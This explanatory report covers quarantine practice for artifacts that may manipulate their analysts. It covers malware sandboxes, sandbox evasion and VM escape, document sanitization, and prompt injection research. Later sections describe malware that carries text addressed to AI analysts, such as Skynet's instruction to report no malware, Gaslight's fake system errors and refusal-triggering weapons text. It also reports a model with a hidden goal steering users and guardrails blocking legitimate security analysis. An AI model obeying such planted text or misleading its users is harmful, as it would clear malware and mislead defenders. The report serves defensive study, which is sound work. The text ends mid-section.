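# Quarantine protocols for analyzing artifacts that may be optimized to manipulate the analyst

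## What it means for an artifact to target whoever examines it

A quarantine protocol is a set of rules for studying something that may harm whoever studies it. Laboratories have long had such rules for pathogens. Similar rules exist, though some have only been proposed, for objects made of information, such as a file, the image of a seized disk, a radio signal, or the output of an AI system that nobody fully trusts. This report calls such an object the *artifact*, and the person or AI model that examines it and reports on it the *analyst*. Most makers of artifacts don't have the analyst in mind, but some design the artifact so that examining it serves the maker's own ends.

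Most of the known quarantine rules come from four fields. Malware analysts run suspect code in a sandbox, an isolated, disposable computing environment, and watch what it does. Digital forensic examiners work on copies of seized data, sometimes on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks, and some laboratories also limit what examiners are told about the case. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have proposed precautions for signals with recoverable content, which *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) calls information-rich to distinguish them from beacons, which prove only that a transmitter exists. AI safety researchers have studied boxing, which limits an AI system to a few controlled ways of affecting the world, such as a text conversation with a human gatekeeper who could release it.

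### Executing and persuading

An artifact can target its analyst by making a machine execute something or by making a reader believe or do something. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a catalog of the ways knowledge can do harm, mentions both routes when it says that a superintelligent AI that can only exchange text with its gatekeepers "might hack or talk its way out of its confinement."

In a hypothetical example, a company's security team receives a file from an unknown sender containing a program and a ten-page letter. The letter argues, politely and in technical detail, that the file is harmless and that the analyst should pass it on to the engineers who need it.

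The program does nothing until a processor runs it, and its effect then depends on the machine's operating system, unpatched flaws and network. The letter is harmless to the processor but takes effect when someone reads it, and that effect depends on what the reader knows, whom she trusts and how much time she has. Defenses against the program deny it a place to run or a resource to use. They have no counterpart for the letter, because an analyst has to follow its argument to judge it, whereas she can study the program for days without running it.

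### Three jobs of a quarantine

A quarantine limits what the artifact can reach, such as disks, networks and other machines. It also limits what may leave the place of analysis, including copies, extracts and the analyst's own report. Finally, it limits which people and AI models are exposed to the content.

A sealed room doesn't do all of these jobs, although it seems to, and so people often treat them as one. Suppose the team opens the file in a flawless sandbox. The program starts, tries to contact a server, finds no network and stops, and the team wipes the sandbox. But the analyst has also read the letter, which mentions on page four that the program checks for updates when it starts. She takes this as the explanation for the attempted connection, records the file as harmless and forwards it to the engineers, whose machines do have a network. The program has left quarantine in an ordinary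 email, without any flaw in the sandbox. A cap on the volume of outgoing data wouldn't have helped much either, because the one word "harmless" was enough to get the file released.

Exposing more readers to the artifact causes problems that are harder to notice. The analyst had doubts about page six, so she asked two colleagues to read it and pasted the whole letter into the case log, where an AI model prepares summaries for management. The letter now has four readers instead of one. Her colleagues' agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. If all three people reached their verdict by reading the same letter, it may have led them into the same error.

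### Persuasion, manipulation and harmful truths

Persuasion is influence on a reader's beliefs or choices through content. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, distinguishes persuasion from coercion because the target can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. Its definition includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is a form of manipulation. According to a later paper from the same group, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026),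 rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny, whereas manipulation gets around that scrutiny.

Many accounts also treat covertness as part of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as most dangerous when its targets do not fully realize how or why their judgment is shifting. El-Sayed and colleagues, however, note a philosopher's counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be covert.

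In the invented letter, a page that lists the program's functions and explains how to confirm each one is rational persuasion, while a page that relies on a deadline and a famous name is manipulation. One letter can contain both. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. A quarantine rule that admitted argument and blocked manipulation would therefore need someone to sort the pages, and whoever read them to do so would also be exposed to the manipulation.

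Honest argument does not guarantee a good result either. The same paper describes a person who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm, which is damage to someone's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which is a change of belief or behavior that turns out badly for the person. An analyst might reason flawlessly from ten pages of true statements and still release a hostile program because those pages left out a crucial fact.

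Harm from true statements is the subject of Bostrom's typology. He defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and he sets false information aside because many of its harms are obvious. An artifact of unknown intent may carry either, so a quarantine has to cover his categories and also the falsehoods he leaves out. Several of the categories fit the file closely:

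- An *information system hazard* is the risk that some input will disrupt a non-human information system. Viruses and Trojan horses belong here, and so would the program.
- A *biasing hazard* arises when information triggers or amplifies a reader's biases. Bostrom's example is an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number on the wheel gave higher estimates, though the number was plainly irrelevant.
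- An *evocation hazard* lies in the wording. A vivid account of an event can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event leaves dormant.

Bostrom remarks that "the gullible often have reason to avoid the highly persuasive," which supports limiting an analyst's exposure to the artifact. He also observes that where the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be more information, which is a reason not to isolate the analyst. If the quarantine cuts her off from colleagues and reference works, the letter is her fullest account of what the file is.

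### Why language models blur the line

The distinction between the program and the letter is clear for a human analyst but much less clear for a language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the document under study all reach the model as one sequence of tokens.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting tool whose developer tells a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in his CV that directs the model to approve him, and the model treats the line as an instruction, although the developer meant the CV as data. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI model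 reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction or as a fact about its own situation. A sentence in the ten-page letter could do the same to the model that summarizes the team's cases, for instance by stating that the security review has already ended.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with older security flaws in which data can act as instructions. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills past the memory reserved for it and into the part that controls the machine. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a database command. Engineers largely solved SQL injection with parameterized queries, which set the command's structure before the visitor's text is added. This solution relies on a grammar that lets software distinguish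 commands from content, and natural language has no such grammar. David C therefore thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because it suggests that a similar solution is coming. In his view, prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. OpenAI took the same position that month in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), and compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering.

Developers tag the parts of the sequence to mark which text comes from the operator, the user or an outside tool such as a web browser, and the model should use outside text without obeying it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes of models' internal activity to measure which speaker a model attributes a text to. It found that models rely more on how the text sounds than on its tag. Text that imitates a trusted speaker occupies the same region of the model's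 internal representations as text from that speaker, and the degree of confusion, measured before the model generates its first token, predicts whether an attack will succeed. A model can still resist an injection by recognizing a pattern from training, but this resistance is brittle when the attack is new.

How far could better training go? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical limit. A model represents each piece of text internally as a vector, a list of numbers. Take one such vector and try to tell whether it came from trusted instructions or from untrusted material. If both are equally common, even the best possible guesser errs with probability

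½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two populations of vectors coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At the model's input they must overlap, because a word such as "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it. From this and two further steps they conclude that no mechanism inside such a shared pipeline can guarantee that a model's control decisions (whether to refuse, which tools to use, what to store) are immune to the way an attacker encodes a text. The conclusion excludes a guarantee, and only for models without an enforced separation between trusted and untrusted text. It leaves the failure rate open: with a TV of 0.98, the best guesser would be wrong once in a hundred tries.

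Pant and colleagues show that their security guarantee is unattainable, but even that guarantee would not protect against the letter. It would prevent a model's decisions from depending on how a text is encoded, while expressly allowing them to depend on what the text means, and a well-argued letter works through its meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the related point that even when instructions are separated from data and an AI agent follows no outside instruction, hostile data can still corrupt what the agent does.

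According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real prompt injection attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or secrets, and spotting one has become as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. The comparison with code also has limits, because a program given the same input on the same machine normally does the same thing every time, whereas one attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. A sentence affects a language model somewhat as code affects a computer and somewhat as an argument affects a person, and it may be impossible to tell which is happening in a given case.

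### Capable of misleading, or optimized to mislead

An artifact is optimized to mislead when its maker, or an automated process, has tried variants and kept those that misled readers like the analyst. Other things, such as an outdated manual, mislead without anyone intending it.

Security engineers call these two cases Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by chance, and Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment." The names come from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham on the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove their identity to one another. They described their task as programming Satan's computer and said that programming Murphy's was the more common problem. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that reliable software has to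 withstand random faults, while secure software has to withstand an intelligent adversary who repeatedly looks for the worst failure at the worst time.

A case in Anderson and Needham's paper shows that expert readers can miss even an unintentional flaw for years. In 1982 Denning and Sacco published a three-message protocol for distributing encryption keys. Nobody noticed until 1994 that the recipient of the last message could use it to impersonate the sender to other people. A flaw that somebody had planted and tested against reviewers should be harder to find.

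Suppose a careful reader rejects 95 of every 100 misleading letters. A letter that misleads by accident then has a one in twenty chance of getting past her. Now suppose a writer drafts a hundred misleading letters, tests each on a reader with the same habits, and sends one that got through. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. Drafts by one writer will not be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5 percent. The reader is as skilled as before, but the letter she receives was selected because it fits a gap in her skill. Selection also makes the cues she relies on less reliable, because careful detail and frank admission of small faults are decent signs of honesty only while nobody selects letters for having them.

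Such a search requires a stand-in for the analyst. If the analyst is a widely available AI model, the artifact's maker can test the artifact on the same model as often as he likes. Human analysts are harder to copy, but people share enough habits that testing on others helps. An AI system in conversation can also adjust to the person without any prior testing. In the *LLM Wardens* experiment (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a model with a hidden goal got its human users to make the decision it was aiming for 65.4 percent of the time.

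The analyst usually cannot tell whether an artifact was optimized to manipulate her. A letter refined over a hundred trials may look the same as one from an honest engineer who writes well. Her confidence after reading is weak evidence either way, because the trials would have selected for it. A team that wants to limit what the letter can change therefore has to set those limits before anyone reads it.

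## Malware sandboxes: running hostile code in a disposable machine

Malware analysts run hostile programs on purpose because watching a program is often easier than working out from its code what it would do. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) describe two ways to study an infection. An incident handler can examine the infected machine for traces, which is safer because the malware does not continue to run, or execute a sample and monitor it, which is sometimes much faster. They note that hands-on analysis may be the only way to get details about highly customized malware, which may not be in any antivirus company's database. They recommend running the sample on an isolated test system, never on a machine in everyday use. A sandbox automates this kind of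 test.

### A run from start to finish

Suppose the security team from the earlier example submits its program, the one that came with the ten-page letter, to a sandbox. The analyst begins with static inspection, examining the file without running it. She computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and looks it up among known malware. She also reads the text stored in the file and the list of operating system functions it calls. If the hash matches a known threat, she doesn't need to risk running the program. But many malware authors pack their programs, compressing the code so that it unpacks only at run time, and static inspection then finds little. According to *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021), packing and other ways of obscuring code forced the security community to rely on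 running samples, although that takes more resources.

The analyst then puts the program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer (the guest) that runs as software on a real one (the host). The guest starts from a snapshot, a saved copy of a clean system, so anything the program deletes, encrypts or infects belongs to a copy. The snapshot also makes the results easier to interpret, because the analyst knows what the system looked like before the program ran.

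The network is harder to arrange. A live connection could let the program attack other machines or report back to its maker, but without one it may stop early, as it did in the earlier example. Analysts therefore often connect the guest to simulated services. A second machine answers every request for a site's address, returns a plausible web page and accepts outgoing mail without delivering it. The program receives enough of a response to continue, and the analyst can see what it tried to send. Simulated services can't supply whatever the maker's real server would have sent, such as a second program.

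Disconnecting a machine can also cause damage. Souppaya and Scarfone describe malware that periodically contacts another machine and may overwrite the hard drive if the connection fails. In a disposable guest, an analyst can observe this behavior without losing the data that would be destroyed on an employee's laptop.

*A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial sandboxes commonly restrict ordinary web traffic but allow programs to look up domain names. The researchers used those lookups to send their own test results out of the sandboxes. Any permitted traffic, even if it looks harmless, can therefore carry data out of the quarantine.

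While the program runs, the sandbox records its system calls, which are requests for the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) lists network communications, file operations and changes to the Windows registry (a database of settings) among the things that sandboxes log. Recording these actions counters disguise, because the log shows which files a program opened even if it has the name of an update tool.

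A sandbox designer must decide whether to put the recorder inside or outside the guest. Maffia and colleagues explain that a recorder inside the guest collects detailed information but is easier for the sample to detect. A recorder outside is harder to detect, but its view of the machine makes it difficult to reconstruct what the program was doing. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend keeping the host uninfected so that the handler can monitor the guest from there. They also recommend using trusted tools from elsewhere to examine infected machines, because malware may have altered a machine's own security tools so that they no longer report it.

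After a set time, often a few minutes, the sandbox condenses the log into a report of the files the sample created, the addresses it contacted and the settings it changed, usually with a verdict on whether it is malicious. The report reduces exposure because other teams can use it to check their own machines for the same traces without handling the sample.

Finally, the team discards the guest and restores the clean snapshot. Some malware can survive a restart, an ability called persistence, and would otherwise contaminate the next analysis. Souppaya and Scarfone note that reloading a known good image eradicates any compromise inside the guest, unless the virtualization software itself is compromised.

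### Evasion

A sample can evade analysis by checking for signs of a sandbox and doing nothing harmful if it finds any. Maffia and colleagues give the example of a guest with a single processor, which is rare in modern computers but occurs in sandboxes because operators save money by giving each guest few resources. Other signs they give are the recognizable names of virtual hardware and the extra time some operations take in a virtual machine. A sample can also wait until the sandbox's time runs out.

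Running malware in a sandbox may reveal little about what it does. Sui and colleagues, in their paper on bypass rules, describe how StealC, a program that steals information, checks the machine's memory size and language, and later compares the date with an expiry date in its code. If the expiry date has passed, it exits before contacting its operators. An analyst who ran an expired copy in a standard sandbox would see it start, check the machine and exit.

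Disposability makes evasion easier because a guest restored from a snapshot a minute ago has little browser history, few documents and a short event log. The study by Sui and colleagues cites earlier research that used such traces of wear to tell real machines from sandboxes with 92.86 percent accuracy. Sandbox operators responded by artificially aging their images. They have also become good at hiding the virtual hardware. When Sui and colleagues ran 269 established checks for virtual machines, an average of 9.1 percent came up positive on three real workstations, compared with at most 7.6 percent in any sandbox. Many of the workstation positives came from virtualization features that Windows 11 switches on by default.

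The study then looked for traces of AI software, such as the folders that coding assistants create. Twelve of these traces appeared on the workstations but in none of the sandboxes. However, the three workstations had many AI tools installed, and the researchers present them as a proof of concept rather than as typical computers. Malware that stayed inactive wherever these traces were missing would also stay inactive on many of the computers it was meant to attack.

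Maffia and colleagues built a tool that recognizes 53 techniques for evading analysis and bypasses them so that the program keeps running. They used it to run 183,340 Windows programs, including a benign control group. More than 40 percent of the malware collected in 2020 used at least one of the techniques, up from about 30 percent in 2016. Checks for virtual machines became less common over that period, probably because so many company servers are now virtual that malware avoiding them would miss valuable targets.

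The security company Picus analyzed over 1.1 million malicious files from 2025. Sandbox evasion ranked fourth among the techniques it found, according to Cyber Magazine's *Picus Red Report 2026 Finds 38% Drop in Ransomware Attacks*. Fixed Intel, a site that republished the findings, gives its share as 20 percent of samples. This figure isn't comparable with the 40 percent from 2020, because Picus counted only the detection of sandboxes and virtual machines, while the earlier study also counted tricks against debuggers and other tools.

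A quiet run, in which the file does nothing suspicious, is evidence that the file is harmless, but how strong that evidence is depends on who made the file. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 files are malicious, that only 20 of those detect the sandbox and stay quiet, and that all 900 harmless files are quiet. Then 20 of the 920 quiet files are malicious, so a quiet run lowers the chance of malice from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the makers of the malicious files had tested them against the same sandbox beforehand, and 90 stayed quiet as a result, a quiet run would lower the chance only to 90 in 990, or about 9 percent.

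Analysts can counter evasion by running a sample on physical hardware, or in several environments, and comparing the behavior. They can also find the check in the code and make the sandbox skip it, which takes expert labor. The paper on bypass rules automates this last method. A language model reads the record of a run that ended early and writes a rule that skips the suspected check, and the sandbox runs the sample again. If the rule fails, the model gets information about the failure and tries again. Of 334 real samples, 79 percent ran further than before, though they may not have shown everything they could do.

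### Escape

Escape means that code inside the guest takes control of something outside it. A virtual machine is isolated only as long as the software that simulates it has no exploitable flaw.

On March 4, 2025, Broadcom, which owns the virtualization company VMware, published *VMSA-2025-0004*, an advisory on three flaws in VMware products. The most serious one, according to the advisory, lets someone with administrator rights in a guest run code on the host as the process that operates the virtual machine. It arises from a gap between checking a value and using it, which can cause data to be written outside the memory reserved for it. The second flaw lets an attacker who controls that process write into the kernel, the core of the host's system, and escape the restrictions on the process. The third leaks memory. Broadcom had information that attackers were already exploiting all three, and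 it offered patches but no workaround. Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since confirmed that ransomware attackers use the second flaw.

Broadcom's advisory covers virtual machines in general, but it is relevant to malware analysis. The most serious flaw requires administrator rights, which analysts often give samples so that they will show all their behavior. Serious flaws continued to appear after 2025. ThaiCERT's *Broadcom Patches Critical VM Escape Vulnerability in VMware Workstation and Fusion* (2026) describes another critical escape flaw, which Broadcom patched in its desktop products in September 2026. A month later, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw that let a guest read the host's memory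 in a company's live sandboxes.

Analysts prepare for escape by patching quickly, keeping nothing valuable on the host, and using an air gap to limit what escaped code can reach. These measures help even against an unknown flaw. Evasion is harder to prepare for because the isolation holds and the run produces a clean report.

### Removing the code and keeping the document

Many people who receive a suspicious document only want to read it and don't need to know what its code does. They can use file sanitization, also called content disarm and reconstruction. The software treats every file as potentially hostile, extracts the content the reader needs, and builds a new file from it. It does not have to recognize an attack, so novelty gives an attack little advantage. Some products remove the parts of a document that can execute, such as macros, and keep the rest of its structure. Others convert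 the document to an image.

Journalists have to open documents from strangers, and any document may contain malware that targets the software used to open it. Dangerzone, a free program for journalists, reduces each document to images of its pages. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone*, the program converts more than 20 file types in a sandbox without network access. It turns the document into a PDF, if it isn't one already, and then turns each page into raw pixels, a long list of color values. Outside the sandbox, it assembles the pixels into a new PDF.

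The dangerous step, opening the original document, takes place inside the sandbox because a hostile document could exploit a flaw in the software that displays it. Only color values leave the sandbox, and they are much simpler to process safely than an office document with its fonts, scripts and embedded objects. If the document does compromise the sandbox, it has no network through which to contact its maker. The developers have also added a layer of isolation around the conversion. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) explains this layer.

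Micah Lee, who developed the program, compares the process to printing a document and scanning it back in. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with* describes the result as the content displayed on the screen, "nothing less and, crucially, nothing more."

Converting the ten-page letter removes the program embedded in it, because the new PDF contains pictures of the ten pages, and no part of a picture can run. The conversion keeps everything that was visible on the page, including every word of the letter, the letterhead, the famous name and the deadline. It also makes the words readable by software again. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) explains that Dangerzone uses optical character recognition, which identifies the letters in a picture, to add searchable text to the PDF. The AI model that summarizes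 the team's cases can therefore read the sanitized letter as easily as the original.

Conversion to pixels offers some protection against text aimed at AI models. If the job applicant in the earlier example had written his line in white letters on a white page, the pixels would contain no trace of it for the character recognition software to find. A visible sentence would still pass through unchanged, as would faint or tiny print that the software can read.

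Sanitization can make the letter harder to judge. Dangerzone removes metadata, such as the author's name and the creation date, to protect sources. An analyst who wonders whether an engineer at a known company wrote the letter might want that information. She would have to keep the original in quarantine and let someone with suitable tools examine it there.

### The assumption that the report is safe to read

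Both practices assume that their output is safe for a person to read. For code, this assumption is sound, because a log entry about a deleted file doesn't delete anything and a picture of a page doesn't run the page's code. A reader could still click on a hostile web address, so analysts customarily put brackets around the dot in the address to keep software from treating it as a link.

Analysts customarily write hostile addresses in a safe form to protect the reader's computer. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), a report on malware that contains a message for AI models, follows this custom but prints the message in full. An AI model that reads the report therefore also reads the message.

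A sandbox report also contains a lot that the sample's maker chose, such as file names, site names and any text the program displays. Suppose the team's program calls its process "update check" and contacts a server with "updates" in its name. The sandbox records both names correctly, so an analyst who has never opened the letter still reads the maker's explanation, in a report she trusts because her own equipment produced it.

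Evasion depends on the same trust. The program can stay inside the sandbox and still succeed if it leaves a true record that leads the analyst to a false conclusion. Its code then targets her judgment. The usual remedy is to get the program to reveal more, by making the machine image look used or skipping a check. This would not work on the letter, which has no hidden behavior to reveal.

In NIST's guidance, Souppaya and Scarfone advise some caution about text. They want help desks to have information about virus hoaxes, false warnings that spread because people believe them, and they want users to confirm an alert before forwarding it. They also tell incident handlers to validate what they read on public mailing lists. A team could likewise treat the words in a sandbox report as an outsider's statements that need confirmation.

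### Practices that other fields could borrow

The four practices most worth copying are disposability, logging, known test samples and repeatable runs. Each is easy to apply to machines but harder with readers.

A team can discard an infected virtual machine, but it can't return an analyst to her state before she read a suspect letter. It can still have a colleague who hasn't read the letter decide whether to release it from quarantine. If the analyst is an AI model, the team can come closer to restoring its earlier state by starting a new conversation without the letter, provided the system has stored nothing from the old one.

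Sandbox logs are valuable because they don't depend on what the artifact's maker claims. Someone reading a letter could keep a roughly equivalent log by writing down her estimate of the risk before she opens it and again after each page. A colleague could then see which page changed her mind and check its claims against other evidence, though the log wouldn't show whether the change was justified.

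Test samples let an operator find weaknesses before an attacker does. A public toolkit called al-khaser performs the checks that evasive malware uses, without doing harm. Sui and colleagues, in the paper on bypass rules, ran it in four major sandboxes and found that 17 of its 228 checks got past at least one of them. Test sets also need legitimate programs. Maffia and colleagues found that such programs commonly use four techniques with a reputation as anti-analysis tricks, so an alarm based on those four would often be false. A collection of letters for testing analysts would also need both honest and misleading letters.

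Repetition may be the hardest practice to transfer. The experiments on bypass rules used 13,778 sandbox runs for 334 samples, about 41 runs each, and every run could begin from the same clean state. Maffia and colleagues published their tool's source code and sample hashes so that others could repeat the work. A person can read a letter for the first time only once, so 41 first readings require 41 people, who will differ in knowledge and temperament. An AI model can read the same letter afresh as often as the tester likes, but its answers may vary between readings, so a single safe result is weak evidence of how often it would be misled.

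## Malware that addresses the AI model examining it

Sandbox evasion targets the machine that runs a sample, but some malware now also carries text meant for a language model that reads the sample. Many security teams extract the readable text from a suspect file, or decompile its machine code into something like source code, and ask a model what the file does. Check Point Research describes setups in which the model operates the analysis tools itself and can run commands on a computer.

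### Skynet: a request for a clean verdict

In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Text inside the program suggests that its author called it Skynet. The program checks for signs of a virtual machine, collects a few files and sets up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. Its code also contains a short English passage with instructions for an AI model to forget its earlier ones, do an unrelated task and reply that it has found no malware.

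Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-4.1. Both continued the analysis, and neither gave the reply requested in the passage. The researchers thought the passage was badly written and could only speculate about why the author had included it. The program prints the data it collects on the screen instead of sending it anywhere, so it may have been a test. The failure of one clumsy passage against two models is little evidence of what a careful writer could do.

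Skynet was the first publicly documented case, but an earlier one has since been found. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an overview from the security group Cisco Talos, traces the technique to FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The script begins with a two-line comment, which is a note in source code that the computer skips. In it, the malware's author tells AI models that they need not analyze the script and describes it as harmless arithmetic, though it contains none. Like the ten-page letter discussed above, the comment relies on a false description of the file, whereas Skynet's passage relies on a command.

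Over the following 15 months, at least four other groups or individuals copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts. This isn't evidence that the comment worked, because a comment is easy to add and can't break the script. Fetterman's team collected 84 samples from four malware families that address AI models. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35 percent of test runs.

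### macOS.Gaslight: a fabricated breakdown

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a working backdoor for Macs that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal on May 22, 2026. The backdoor gives its operator a remote command line and can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the system's password store. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

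The program contains 38 fabricated system messages, totaling 3.5 kilobytes of text. Some report expired access tokens, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated operation failures, and others warn of nonexistent security flaws. The text imitates the formatting that an AI triage tool (one that does the initial sorting of new samples) might use to separate its own messages from the sample. If the imitation succeeds, the model treats the messages as reports from its own software and its session as broken. It might then abort the analysis, shorten it or refuse to continue.

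None of the reported messages depends on the model's assessment of the file. The human equivalent would be a letter with a forged IT notice in the middle, warning the analyst that her computer is about to shut down. Training a model to ignore commands inside a file may not be enough, since an error message isn't a command. Training it to ignore errors would be unsafe, because sessions do sometimes run out of memory and an agent has to respond.

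It is unknown whether the messages have ever stopped an analysis. SentinelLABS examined the program without running it, partly because the sample lacks settings that the operator supplies at run time, and it reports no test of the messages on a model. The pattern-matching engines on VirusTotal still did not flag the file when the report came out, but they don't rely on a language model's verdict, so this doesn't show that the messages worked.

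### Forbidden text: a triggered refusal

Also in June 2026, researchers found spyware that opened with text about nuclear and biological weapons. It belonged to the Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades campaign against software developers. The attackers published infected packages in public libraries of software components, and the packages stole passwords and access keys from the machines of programmers who downloaded them. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, the broader campaign had reached 471 package versions. In the newer Python packages, the malicious JavaScript file began with a long comment that combined fake system instructions with requests that AI models are trained to refuse.

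The attackers did not need the model to comply. They needed it to refuse, or a guardrail to refuse for it. A guardrail is a separate safety layer that checks what goes into a model and what comes out, and cuts off the response if either looks dangerous. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a sample from the same campaign for the software security company JFrog. Cohen gave one file to several models through chat interfaces, through direct programming access (an API), inside a coding agent and on a local machine:

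- Every Claude setup blocked the analysis.
- Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but its guardrail blocked the response over the API.
- ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

In the blocked cases, the unfinished responses had already mentioned the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before the guardrail replaced them with a refusal, so the models had not been fooled. These results are the clearest demonstration that any of these texts can work as intended, although they cover one file and will change as companies adjust their guardrails. Cohen reports no case in which a refusal led a company's scanner to let the package through. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* adds that one user's chat with Claude Fable paused on such a file,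 and calls that test unscientific.

Two months later the technique appeared in an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, that downloads another piece of malware and contains a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, notes that the group has previously passed targets to Sandworm, a team linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET inferred the comment's purpose from its content. Neither account gives evidence that a scanner in Ukraine stopped reading the script, or that the target used one.

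Attackers have tried other ways to stop an analysis. ESET mentions a package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a test string from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic had published the string so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Anyone who could get it into a document could make Claude refuse, and Claude kept refusing as long as the string stayed in the conversation's history. Anthropic had disabled this effect by May 2026.

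### Wrong answers and missing answers

Skynet's text works only if the model gives a specific wrong answer despite the evidence in the code. A model misled by Gaslight's messages may still judge the code correctly, but it acts on false information about its own situation. The forbidden text can work even when the model makes no mistake, because a guardrail may end the analysis while the model is describing the malware correctly. A more discerning model is therefore a good defense against text like Skynet's and may help against text like Gaslight's, but it doesn't help against the forbidden text if the guardrail still makes the final decision.

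A false clean verdict can get a file released without any further mistake, but a refused or aborted analysis does so only if a person or program treats the missing verdict as a pass. Suppose a scanner quarantines a file only when the model's answer contains the word "malicious." A refusal without that word lets the file through, even though the model never called it safe. A developer makes the same mistake by asking a chatbot about a package, getting no useful answer and installing it anyway.

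### The Cloudflare experiment

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested how well false safety claims work. In March 2026, its researchers found scripts written to influence the AI models auditing them on Workers, its service for running customers' code on its network. Many of the suspect scripts at the time were for disguising internet traffic. One contained thousands of lines of repetitive notices in several languages telling AI models that the code was safe.

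Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports two rounds of tests. In the first, which took 2,700 model calls, the researchers put a block of such notices at the top of short code excerpts of about 2,000 tokens. They concluded that the notices mostly backfired. Most of the cheaper models became more suspicious when they encountered too many safety claims.

The researchers then noticed that the excerpts and the comment placement were unrealistic, because a real auditor sees the whole file and attackers sometimes scatter comments through it. For the second round, they spread varying numbers of comments through 100 scripts they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive, and gave the scripts to seven models in 18,400 calls. Four of the models were fast and cheap ("non-frontier"), and three were their makers' flagship systems ("frontier"). Cloudflare does not name any of them.

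The effect depended on the model and the number of reassuring comments. The most vulnerable cheap model detected 90 percent of the scripts without added comments and 67 percent with as few as 20. Another cheap model flagged 91 percent at 1,000 comments because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. A third detected less than its baseline at every volume, with almost no difference between a few comments and a thousand. One flagship model barely reacted to small numbers of comments but rose from 67 to 76 percent at 1,000. Detection often followed a U-shaped curve, falling with a few comments and rising again with a thousand.

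Cloudflare also sorted the results by the share of the file that the comments took up, and by file size:

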